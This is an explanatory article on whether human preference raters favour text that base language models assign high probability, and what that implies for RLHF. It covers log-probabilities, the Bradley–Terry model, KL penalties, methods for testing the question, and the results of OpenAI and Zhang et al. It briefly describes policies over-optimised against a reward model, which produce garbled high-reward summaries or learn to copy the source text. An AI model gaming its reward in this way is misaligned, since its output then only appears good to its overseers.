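# Do people prefer text that a base language model finds probable, and what would that mean for RLHF?

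## What are log-probabilities, preference judgements and RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two texts is better. It became widely known through ChatGPT and is still one stage in the training of most chat assistants. Before RLHF, a language model already assigns a probability to any piece of text. If people tend to prefer texts to which the model already gave a high probability, then part of what RLHF teaches was in the model from the start.

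One comparison can illustrate both a preference judgement and the probability of a text. A Reddit user asked about Dutch law after a car crash. The other driver had right of way, but the user suspected him or her of speeding and wanted to know whether an investigation could establish the speed. A rater working for OpenAI read two summaries of the post. The first, from a model that had gone through RLHF, begins "car accident caused me 2-3m damage to my car", which mistakes the two to three metres the car slid for damage. In the second, written by a human, the poster suspects speeding but cannot prove it, and asks how to get an investigation. The rater chose the second with a confidence of 8. OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), the public release of the project's code and data, includes this comparison as its sample record. The record contains no probabilities, but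 anyone with a suitable model can feed it the post and compute how probable each summary is as a continuation. This would show whether the rater chose the more probable summary, and repeating it for tens of thousands of such choices would show how often raters do so.

### Tokens, probabilities and their logarithms

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a conditional probability, which is the probability that the token comes next given the tokens so far. A base model is a language model trained only on this prediction task, using a very large amount of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example of a base model's output. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, was given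 the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then ran on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁ to tₙ, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

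p(y | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose the response to the crash post is "Driver wants an investigation", that each word is one token, and that a base model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given everything before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1/8 | −2.08 |
| wants | 1/4 | −1.39 |
| an | 1/4 | −1.39 |
| investigation | 1/2 | −0.69 |

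The product is 1/256. For a text of realistic length, it would have dozens of zeros after the decimal point, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The total log-probability is that sum, here −5.55. The mean log-probability is the total divided by the number of tokens, here −1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability, here 4, which means that the model's uncertainty at each step was, on average, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means a more predictable text.

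The total and the mean can rank texts in opposite orders. If we lengthen the example to "Driver wants an investigation after a crash" and give each of the three new tokens a probability of 1/2, the total falls to −7.62, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The mean rises to −1.09, because the new tokens were easier to predict than the old ones on average. Length has a large effect on the total in practice. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that a response's probability generally decays exponentially with its length, so the ratio between the probabilities of two independent responses tends to be huge or tiny, especially when their lengths differ. In the crash comparison, the chosen summary has 33 words and the rejected one has 28, so the total tends to favour the rejected summary regardless of how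 natural either one sounds.

### How researchers collect preferences

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the response that a rater preferred. Asking raters to choose rather than score is a practical decision. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the forerunner of OpenAI's summary project, found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, while comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Comparisons are also noisy. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On summaries, they agreed with their hired raters only 46% of the time. Some raters seem to have used copying as a quick check on accuracy, since a sentence copied from the original post is unlikely to be wrong, and the trained models learned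 to copy. If raters prefer probable text, models could learn to produce it in the same way.

OpenAI put much more effort into its raters for the 2020 project. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes about 80 contractors, whom the company found through vendor sites and paid by the hour rather than per summary. OpenAI gave them an onboarding process, a shared chat room and one-to-one video calls, and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. In each judgement, a rater compared two summaries of a Reddit post and picked the better one. The posts all came with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary by the person who wrote the post. The released dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

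The raters first wrote down what they took each summary to mean on its own, and only then read the original post, though they could edit their notes afterwards. In the crash case, the rater's note on the summary they later preferred was "Unclear what happened", while the garbled summary had at least suggested an accident caused by fast driving. So the rater preferred the summary that had been harder to understand at first, presumably because it matched the post better. This is only one case, but it shows that such judgements can go against ease of reading.

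OpenAI taught the raters its own definition of summary quality. In a separate exercise, they scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. None of these criteria explicitly includes familiar or predictable wording, although coherence could partly reflect it. One human-written summary of a football story in the released data received 5 for accuracy, 4 for coverage, 2 for coherence and 3 overall. The overall score is lower than the scores for accuracy and coverage, as one would expect if the way a summary was written mattered separately from its content. The raters also tended to prefer longer summaries, which complicates any comparison with total log-probability.

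### From choices to scores

To train on choices one needs a rule that connects them to numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. In terms of odds, a lead of d multiplies the odds of winning by exp d.

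The scores are on a logarithmic scale, like log-probabilities, so the two are easy to combine in one equation. The formula does not restrict what can affect a score. If raters favour accuracy, length or wording they have met many times before, the fitted scores will reflect that, whether or not the instructions mentioned it.

### The stages of RLHF

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the standard RLHF procedure into three phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train a base model further on good examples of the task to produce the supervised model. In the summary project, OpenAI started with models trained on internet text, mainly ones with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and trained them to predict the TL;DRs that Reddit users had written.

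In the second phase, developers sample pairs of responses, usually from the supervised model, collect raters' preferences between them, and fit a reward model. The reward model is typically a copy of the supervised model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. Training maximises the probability of the raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry formula by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs.

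The third phase is reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more frequent. OpenAI ran this loop for a million summaries. The training needs some restraint, because the reward model has learned from a narrow range of texts and its scores are unreliable outside that range. In one OpenAI example, the text to be summarised is a post by a 28-year-old who wonders whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. A policy pushed too hard towards high reward produced a summary that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

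The restraint is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. With π for the policy and π_ref for the reference, the aim is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

where E is the average over prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself writes. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty: a large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it chase reward. Writing the penalty out for a single response shows more clearly what is going on. In effect the policy receives

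r(x, y) − β log π(y | x) + β log π_ref(y | x)

and the last term is β times the total log-probability of the response under the reference model. The gymnastics summary would pay heavily here, since hardly any model of ordinary English would give that string of words a high probability.

Two later developments have not changed this objective. Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Training also uses more data and more stages. Lambert contrasts InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, which used roughly 10,000 examples for its supervised stage and 33,000 prompts for its reward model, with the openly documented Tülu 3, which used about a million examples and a million preference pairs. As of 2026, leading models go through many further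 rounds, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Because preference training is now one part of a longer process, its influence on the finished model is harder to isolate.

### Which model is the reference?

The reference is normally the supervised model and only rarely the base model. Rafailov and colleagues define it as the initial supervised model, and *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls this typical. Lambert adds that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI's summary project and InstructGPT both kept their policies close to the supervised model they started from. InstructGPT applied the penalty token by token, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The objective for the main InstructGPT models also included a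 term that rewarded the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text from the base model's pretraining data. This term preserves the ability to predict such text but doesn't directly reward a response for being probable.

Papers differ in which model they use as the reference and in what they call it. The 2019 forerunner had no supervised stage for its summaries and penalised distance from the pretrained model itself. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey, calls the usual reference "the base model", but in most real systems that model has already been fine-tuned on the task, for example on many thousands of TL;DRs. The KL penalty then favours text that is probable under the fine-tuned model, rather than text that is probable on the internet at large. The fine-tuned model's probabilities overlap with the pretrained model's,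 since one was trained from the other, but the two models can rank a given pair of summaries differently.

Whether the reference is the base model or a supervised model matters once probability enters the reward. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters' scores are the sum of a response's true usefulness and a typicality term, which is α times the response's total log-probability under the base model. The paper also uses the base model as the reference. The reward then contains α log π_ref(y | x) and the penalty contributes β log π_ref(y | x), so the same log-probability counts twice, with a combined weight of α + β. If the reference is a supervised model, the two terms can't be combined this way, because one favours responses to which the base model assigns high probability and the other favours those to which the supervised model does. Double counting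 then occurs only to the extent that the two models agree.

For example, a base model used as the reference might be a hundred times as likely to write one summary as another that is equally useful. If the reward depends only on usefulness, the penalty leads the trained policy to keep that hundred-to-one ratio. The ratio rises above a hundred to one if the reward also increases with probability under the base model.

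## How can one test whether preferences track base-model probability?

Anyone with an open base model can use the public TL;DR comparisons to test whether raters prefer more probable text. The test is hard to do correctly because several details of the method can create a false agreement between preference and probability or hide a real one.

### Scoring a summary

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's summary project with open models and documented its data. They count 92,858 comparisons in the training split, more than OpenAI's paper reports. Each record contains the subreddit, the post and its title, two summaries labeled by source, the rater's choice and sometimes a confidence level. The validation split also contains some comparisons of news summaries, which a test on Reddit posts should leave out.

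Pythia, the family of open models that Huang and colleagues started from, is a reasonable choice for scoring the text's probability because it comes as base models in several sizes. The procedure is as follows.

1. Write out the post in OpenAI's template, which labels the subreddit, the title and the post and ends with "TL;DR:". Reddit users have put that marker next to millions of summaries, so a base model should continue it with a summary even though it has had no training in following instructions.
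2. Leave no space after the colon, and begin the summary with one. Many tokenisers attach a space to the front of the next word, so a stray space at the end of the prompt can distort the probability of the summary's first word.
3. If the post is too long for the model, drop its last paragraph rather than cutting it off in mid-sentence, and use the same shortened post for both summaries.
4. Run the model once over the post and the summary together, and add up the log-probabilities of the summary's tokens only. The post's tokens provide the context and don't count towards the score.
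5. Do the same for the other summary and subtract one score from the other, recording both the total and the mean, since length affects them differently.

It is also not obvious whether to score an end-of-text token or whether to put examples in the context. Huang and colleagues append an end-of-text token to each summary. Scoring it includes the probability that the text stops there, which may be low for a base model because web pages usually continue. OpenAI filled the context of its pretrained models with as many example posts and good summaries as fitted into 1,999 tokens. Examples show what kind of summary should follow, but they also shift the model's probabilities towards their own style. It is safest to run the test each way and report whether the answer changes.

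Any base model trained on web pages may have seen some of these posts with their original TL;DRs. That would raise the scores of the human-written summaries in particular, so a careful test includes a run on pairs with no human-written summaries.

### Why the comparison has to stay within one post

It is tempting to pool all the summaries and correlate their log-probabilities with their ratings. These invented figures show what can go wrong:

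| Post | Summary | Mean log-probability | Rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A break-up | A | −2.0 | 5 |
| A break-up | B | −2.4 | 6 |
| A disk repair | C | −4.0 | 2 |
| A disk repair | D | −4.4 | 3 |

Across the four summaries, higher probability goes with higher ratings, but within each post the less probable summary is rated higher. The repair post is full of part numbers, which make any summary of it improbable, and it is also hard to summarise well. Its summaries therefore have both lower probabilities and lower ratings, so pooling the posts produces a correlation that could be mistaken for a preference for probable text.

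Comparing two summaries of the same post controls for the post's content. Let c(x) be the amount that post x adds to the log-probability of every summary of it. This term is in both summaries' scores, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Controlling for content also helps in readability research. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) correlates sentences' mean surprisal, or negative log-probability, with how easily people read them. The results vary less between language models when the analysis controls for what the text is about.

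### The agreement rate

The simplest statistic is the share of pairs in which the chosen summary has the higher score. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this ranking accuracy in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. It requires no assumptions about the form of the relationship and is easy to compare across datasets. But it treats a gap of 0.01 in log-probability the same as a gap of 10, and it can't separate the effect of probability from that of anything correlated with it.

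The test needs a rule for ties. Raters sometimes have no preference, and OpenAI left such cases out when it measured agreement between people. Chen and colleagues also tried including them, and counted the model as correct on a tied pair only if it gave the two responses almost the same probability, which is true of hardly any pair. On AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and responses with several human ratings for each pair, the base model Llama 2 7B was correct on 53% of pairs without the ties and 41.5% with them (using length-normalised probabilities). The drop comes from the rule and is not evidence that raters dislike probable text. Ties in the model's scores are rarer and mostly come from identical summaries. Chen and colleagues' definition counts these as correct, which slightly inflates the rate, so it is better to drop them or count them as half correct.

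Random guessing doesn't always give 50% accuracy. For a dataset with four responses to each prompt, Chen and colleagues counted the model as correct only if it reproduced the whole ranking. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so guessing would succeed about 4% of the time.

### Rank correlation with ratings

The natural statistic for the raters' scores from 1 to 7 is a rank correlation. For example, one post is by a 20-year-old woman who had forgotten to give one boss her schedule from another job. Its seven summaries range from the bare title, with an overall score of 2, to the human-written TL;DR, with a 6. They form 21 pairs, three of which are ties. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs that probability and rating put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (a common variant adjusts for ties). We would compute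 it for each post and then average over posts.

Without ties, Kendall's correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one, so an agreement rate of 55% corresponds to a correlation of 0.10. OpenAI's raters scored accuracy, coverage and coherence separately, so one can check whether probability is related to coherence but not to accuracy, which a single "which is better?" question can't reveal. The drawback of ratings is that many summaries get the same score on a seven-point scale. For another post in OpenAI's published samples, about a boyfriend who plays too many video games, four of the seven summaries received a 7.

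### Regression

A Bradley–Terry regression uses the size of the gap and can include other differences between the summaries:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b Δℓ + c Δz)

Here Δℓ is the difference in log-probability between A and B, and Δz is the difference in some other property, such as length. The regression estimates the coefficients b and c from the raters' choices, and more properties can be added as further terms. OpenAI fitted a regression of this kind to compare its models at equal length, using the identity of each model and the logarithm of the length ratio as predictors.

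Matching is an alternative to adding a covariate. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of responses with the same correctness rating and regressed the choice of the more helpful response on the difference in mean log-probability. They then repeated the regression on all pairs, with the difference in correctness as a covariate. They read b as an estimate of the typicality weight α, which is valid only if the covariates capture everything else that makes a response useful and correlates with its probability. If more probable responses are also clearer, and the regression omits clarity, b will include some of the effect of clarity.

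The crash post, with its chosen summary of 33 words and its rejected one of 28, illustrates how to read such a coefficient. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose the regression gives b = 0.6 for the mean log-probability and c = 0.8 for the logarithm of the length ratio, and the base model gives the chosen summary a mean log-probability of −2.8 and the rejected one −3.3.

- The difference in mean log-probability is 0.5, so it contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. This multiplies the odds of winning by exp 0.30, or 1.35.
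- If the summaries were equally long, the predicted probability of winning would be σ(0.30) = 1.35 / 2.35, about 57%.
- The length ratio contributes 0.8 × ln(33/28) = 0.13. With both terms, the odds are exp 0.43 = 1.54 and the probability of winning is about 61%.

The multiplier of 1.35 applies to odds, so its effect on the win probability depends on the starting point. A summary that would already win 80% of the time has odds of 4, which rise to 5.4, a win probability of 84%. This is a gain of four percentage points, compared with seven for a summary that starts at 50%.

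Papers often give the effect per standard deviation so that models with different spreads can be compared. If the standard deviation of the differences were 0.5, the odds ratio per standard deviation would be the same 1.35, and moving from one standard deviation below zero to one above would raise the win probability from 43% to 57%. The unit matters even more when we switch between the mean and the total. For two summaries of 30 tokens, a difference of 0.5 in the mean is a difference of 15 in the total, so a coefficient of 0.02 on the total would describe the same effect.

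### Sampling error

The standard error of an agreement rate p, measured on n independent pairs, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Zhang and colleagues calculated their agreement rates from 2,500 pairs per dataset. With p near 0.5, that gives a standard error of √(0.25/2,500) = 0.01, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2 percentage points, to each side. A rate of 54% would have an interval from 52% to 56%, which excludes the 50% expected by chance, while a rate of 51% would be compatible with no relationship. Chen and colleagues used samples of 1,000, which gives about 3 points to each side.

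The formula assumes that pairs are independent, but the TL;DR pairs are not fully so. OpenAI drew several summaries for each post, so a post can appear in more than one comparison, and the same human-written summary can be compared with several others. If the model misreads a post, it may get all of that post's pairs wrong. With four pairs per post and a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the 2 points of uncertainty become 2.5. One can account for this by clustering the standard errors by post, or by bootstrapping, which means drawing whole posts at random with replacement, recomputing the rate, and repeating this a few thousand times.

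Using the full training split would shrink the interval to a fraction of a point. With that much data, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant, and decisions such as how to treat length would affect the result far more than chance would.

### How high could agreement go?

No score can match every rater, because raters disagree. In one comparison that OpenAI selected as a hard case, seven raters chose between two summaries of a post about a woman whose mother had left and who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Four chose a slightly inaccurate summary, and three chose one that was accurate but missed the point of the post, so a score could match at most four of the seven.

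Across OpenAI's training data, two raters agreed 72% of the time. Given that rate, the best possible scorer, which always picks the summary most raters prefer, would agree with a random rater between 72% and 83% of the time. If a share q of raters prefers the more popular summary of a pair, two random raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², while this scorer agrees with a random rater with probability q. If q were the same for all pairs, 72% agreement between raters would imply q = 0.83. If raters were instead unanimous on 44% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree 72% of the time, but the scorer would agree with a random rater only 72% of the time. All other cases lie between these two. In OpenAI's data, a majority vote of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for single raters, which is consistent with this range.

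The ceiling also depends on which model wrote the summaries. Raters agreed with one another on 68.6% of pairs from OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and 70.8% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter one, but on only 60.4% of pairs from the larger model after RLHF (with a standard error of 5.9 points). The same calculation puts the ceiling for the RLHF pairs between about 60% and 73%. If preferences agreed with base-model probability on 55% of those pairs, that would be 5 of the 10 to 23 points available above chance, compared with 5 of 22 to 33 in the training data as a whole. This rate can also drop from one set of pairs to another because raters' judgements are noisier, even if their preferences haven't changed.

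### Which model supplies the probabilities?

What the test measures depends on which model scores the text. If raters prefer summaries that a supervised model scores as probable, they may just like summaries that resemble ordinary TL;DRs, since that model was trained on TL;DRs. Chen and colleagues point out that some developers also fine-tune on the preferred responses in the dataset they later use for preference training. One should not test the resulting model on the same pairs.

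With an RLHF-trained scorer the test becomes circular. Chen and colleagues show that if a share a of raters prefers A to B, a policy that optimises the RLHF objective perfectly on that pair satisfies

π(A | x) / π(B | x) = π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x) × (a / (1 − a))^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model assigns B four times the probability of A, and 75% of raters prefer A, which gives odds of 3 to 1. With β = 1, optimal training multiplies the odds of A over B by 3, so the trained policy still favours B, by 4 to 3. With β = 0.5, it multiplies them by 3² = 9, and the policy favours A by 9 to 4. The policy then agrees with the raters because it was trained on their preferences, so the agreement is no evidence that people like probable text. Chen and colleagues found that real training often falls far short of this optimum, but the trained policy's probabilities still depend on the raters' judgements.

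A different problem arises when the scoring model wrote some of the texts. A model tends to give its own samples a high probability. When one of its samples is compared with a human-written summary, the score therefore mostly reflects which one the model wrote, and the agreement rate measures whether raters prefer the model's summary to the human's. Such pairs are common. The data for OpenAI's final reward models include 12,779 comparisons between human-written TL;DRs and samples from a single supervised model, along with 11,346 comparisons between two samples from that same model. When OpenAI measured how well log-probability agreed with raters, it used only pairs in which one model had written both summaries at the same temperature (the randomness setting for sampling). This removes differences in average quality between authors but does not make the scorer independent of the texts, so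 a base model that wrote neither summary is a better choice.

Two scorers can also be too similar to distinguish by their overall agreement with raters. OpenAI's two supervised models ranked 92.7% of the smaller one's pairs in the same order, so their agreement rates with raters could differ by at most 7.3 points. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter in the world, and compared their answers with the preferences of nine language models. On random pairs of Reddit sentences, the models mostly preferred the same sentence and predicted people's choices about equally well. Clear differences appeared only when the researchers selected pairs on which two models disagreed. Someone testing whether raters follow the base model or the supervised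 one should likewise look at pairs that those two models rank differently.

Some tests use the difference between two models' scores. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a chat model on human-written answers, then subtracted a response's log-probability under the original chat model from its log-probability under the fine-tuned one. This score measures how human a response looks rather than how probable it is under a base model, but the procedure is still worth copying. They first checked that the score ranked human answers above the chat model's own on held-out data, which it did in essentially every case. The score then agreed weakly with people's preferences, but when they compared responses of similar length, in bins of 10 words, the agreement fell to chance or reversed. A base-model test could begin with a similar check, for instance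 that the model gives a summary a higher probability after the post it summarizes than after a different post. If the model fails this check, the formatting is probably wrong.

### Rewriting a summary to change its probability

All the tests so far are observational. They use existing summaries, and a more probable summary may also be more accurate or easier to follow. Covariates can adjust only for differences that somebody has measured. An experiment would instead take one summary, rewrite it in less expected words while keeping its content, and ask raters to choose between the two versions. Since both make the same claims about the same post, accuracy and coverage can't explain a preference.

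Rewriting a sentence to change its probability can also change its meaning. Golan and colleagues replaced words in natural sentences to lower the probability one model assigned them without lowering the probability another model assigned. People systematically preferred the natural sentences, even over versions to which a strong model assigned at least as high a probability. But the edits had also changed the meaning, for example from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". The participants were also judging how likely they were to encounter a sentence, and someone can find a sentence likely without thinking it good.

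Language models now make rewrites that stay closer to the original, and researchers use these rewrites to find out what reward models respond to. Even these tend to change grammar or tone along with the intended feature. *RATE* (2024) corrects for this with a second rewrite that reverses the first. For summaries, a model would rewrite the text in rarer words, then rewrite the result in common ones. Raters would compare only the two rewrites, so both would share any general side effects of rewriting. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also checks quality by having two language models grade each rewrite from 1 to 10 for making the intended change and preserving the rest. In a test of human preferences, people other than the raters should also confirm that both versions state the same facts.

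A rewrite can't change a text's probability alone, because it must also change the words or their order. Rare synonyms, for example, make a summary less probable but also harder to read. An experiment should therefore use several kinds of edit, such as unusual synonyms in one set and unusual clause order in another, and check whether equal drops in log-probability reduce a summary's votes equally.

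## What have direct tests found?

Two groups have compared raters' choices with the log-probabilities of the texts they chose between. In 2020, OpenAI found that log-probability predicted its raters' choices poorly, and no better than chance for summaries written by its RLHF-trained model. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues concluded that people systematically favour text to which base models assign high probability. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the pairs of texts they tested. Where their data are most alike, both groups found that log-probability agreed with raters' choices about 54% of the time.

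### OpenAI's agreement tables

OpenAI compared its reward models with four simpler measures that need no preference data: the summary's length, the amount of copying, ROUGE and log-probability. The amount of copying was roughly the share of the summary's two-word sequences that also occur in the post in the same order. ROUGE measures word overlap with a human-written summary. The log-probabilities came from the supervised models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, not from a base model.

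These are the agreement rates with individual raters, in percent, plus or minus one standard error:

| Writer of both summaries | Log-probability, 1.3B scorer | Log-probability, 6.7B scorer | 6.7B reward model | Another rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 58.7 ± 2.0 | 61.9 ± 2.1 | 70.8 ± 1.8 | 68.6 ± 1.7 |
| 6.7B supervised model | 54.5 ± 1.2 | 54.3 ± 1.2 | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 2.6 |
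| 6.7B model after RLHF | 48.0 ± 2.2 | 47.3 ± 2.2 | 62.3 ± 2.1 | 60.4 ± 5.9 |
| 6.7B supervised model, news articles | 45.7 ± 1.4 | 47.6 ± 1.4 | 66.5 ± 1.3 | 66.9 ± 4.3 |

The paper's main text reports only the results for RLHF samples, where log-probability agreed with raters at most 50% of the time and the reward model still agreed 62% of the time. The appendix shows that log-probability did better on the supervised models' summaries, where all four of its agreement rates were more than three standard errors above chance. The hired raters' habits don't seem to explain this, because log-probability also agreed with OpenAI's own researchers 62% to 63% of the time on some of the pairs from the 1.3B model, though with a standard error of almost 5 points.

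The 47.3% rate in the RLHF row has a standard error of 2.2, so it is compatible with 50% and doesn't show that raters dislike probable summaries. The only figure in the table clearly below chance is the 45.7% for the smaller scorer on news articles.

On the 6.7B supervised model's summaries, log-probability also predicted raters' choices less well than two very crude rules: always picking the longer summary would have matched raters 56.9% of the time, and picking the one that copied more, 56.4%. The larger scorer did better than length (54.4%), copying (58.0%) and ROUGE (57.7%) only on the 1.3B model's summaries.

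A larger scorer didn't reliably help. Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters changed log-probability's agreement by +3.2, −0.2, −0.7 and +1.9 points in the four rows. The same increase improved the reward models in every row, by 1.7 to 5.0 points. The two supervised scorers rank most pairs the same way, which left log-probability little room to improve.

Harder pairs don't seem to fully explain why the rate fell on RLHF samples. Raters did agree with each other less often on these pairs, but the reward model was still 12 points above chance, compared with about 20 points on the supervised models' pairs. The raters' choices were therefore still partly predictable, but log-probability did no better than chance at predicting them.

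### Base models on four preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues ran the test with models that they describe as base models, which makes it closer to the question here. Their paper, which is listed in the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is mainly about why RLHF makes models' outputs less varied and how prompting can restore the variety. The evidence on preferences is in an appendix. They drew 2,500 preference pairs from each of four datasets and counted how often each of five models gave the preferred response the higher likelihood. The agreement rates, in percent, were:

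| Dataset | Source of the labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR | People | 54.2 | 56.4 | 52.4 | 54.3 | 51.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2 | 59.8 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 60.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 60.2 | 59.0 |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 61.7 |

The rates for TL;DR summaries are between 1.6 and 6.4 points above chance. Two of the five are below the range of 4 to 12 points that Zhang and colleagues give for all the rates. With a margin of error of about 2 points, the result for Qwen3-4B is compatible with no relationship. The average over the five models is 53.8% for TL;DR and between 58% and 60% for each of the other datasets. Summaries, the best-known case in RLHF research, therefore give the weakest support for the claim.

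GPT-4 made the judgements in UltraFeedback, so the 59% agreement rate there reflects a language model's preferences. One language model might well prefer text that another finds probable, even if people had no such preference. Skywork Preference mixes sources, so it is also hard to interpret as evidence about people. This leaves HelpSteer2 as the main human evidence for an effect of 6 to 11 points.

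Larger models tended to agree more with the labels. On TL;DR, the agreement rate rose by 1.9 points from the small to the large Gemma model and by 2.2 points from the small to the large Llama model. The pattern is less clear across families. Qwen3-4B, one of the two smallest models, had the highest rate on both HelpSteer2 and Skywork Preference. We would expect the rate to rise with size if larger models simply measured typicality more precisely, but also if they had learned more about which answers are good.

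In an earlier version of the paper, submitted anonymously to another conference, Zhang and colleagues described the same rates as the base models' "agreement with the golden annotations" and took them as a sign that pretraining gives the models a leaning towards what people prefer. The later version treats the rates as a measure of bias in the raters. The agreement rate can't show which interpretation is right. If people write and repeat good explanations more often than bad ones, a model trained on their text will find good explanations more probable, and raters who cared only about quality would still agree with it more than half the time.

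### The HelpSteer regression

To test more directly for a bias toward probable text, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They ran two regressions, one on pairs with equal correctness ratings and one on all pairs with correctness as a covariate. They computed the probabilities with two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

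| Base model | Pairs | Typicality weight α on the mean | Standard error | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All 28,283 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | All 28,283 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.83 |

All four weights are positive and many standard errors from zero, even after allowing for dependence between pairs, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

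Zhang and colleagues report odds ratios of 1.42 to 1.47 for one standard deviation of the difference in log-probability, which raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%. They write that these ratios correspond to a gain of 17 to 19 percentage points, but that is the gain for two standard deviations. With an odds ratio of 1.42, a response that is one standard deviation more probable than its rival wins 1.42/2.42 of the time, or 58.7%, and a response that is one standard deviation less probable wins 41.3% of the time, a difference of 17 points. The same calculation for GLM 4.5 gives 59.5% and 40.5%, a difference of 19 points.

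These figures are consistent with the agreement rates. Most pairs differ by less than one standard deviation. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, odds ratios of 1.42 to 1.47 imply that raters choose the more probable response in about 57% of the matched pairs. The rate for HelpSteer2 is similar, at 56% to 61%, although it is a different dataset and its pairs aren't matched on correctness.

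Zhang and colleagues call the effects across all 28,283 pairs slightly smaller than those in the matched pairs. This is true of the weights (α), but the odds ratios per standard deviation are much larger in the full set. An odds ratio of 1.80 raises a 50% chance to 64%. Both can be true only if the differences in mean log-probability vary much more in the full set. Dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by α gives the implied standard deviation, which for Llama is 0.62 in the matched pairs and 1.29 in the full set. Since the matched pairs make up a quarter of the full set, the remaining pairs would need a standard deviation of about 1.4, more than twice that of the matched pairs. Responses that differ in correctness may well differ more in probability, but the paper doesn't explain such a large gap, so the matched estimates are safer to quote.

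Even for these, two responses with the same whole-number rating can differ somewhat in correctness, and a correct response can be incomplete or confusing. The regression also doesn't control for length. So α may reflect differences in correctness, completeness, clarity or length as well as any bias.

The weights also apply to the mean log-probability per token, while the paper's formula for rewards uses the total. When both responses are 200 tokens long, a weight of 0.57 on the mean is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. Working out how such a preference would affect RLHF requires this conversion.

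### How far do the two papers conflict?

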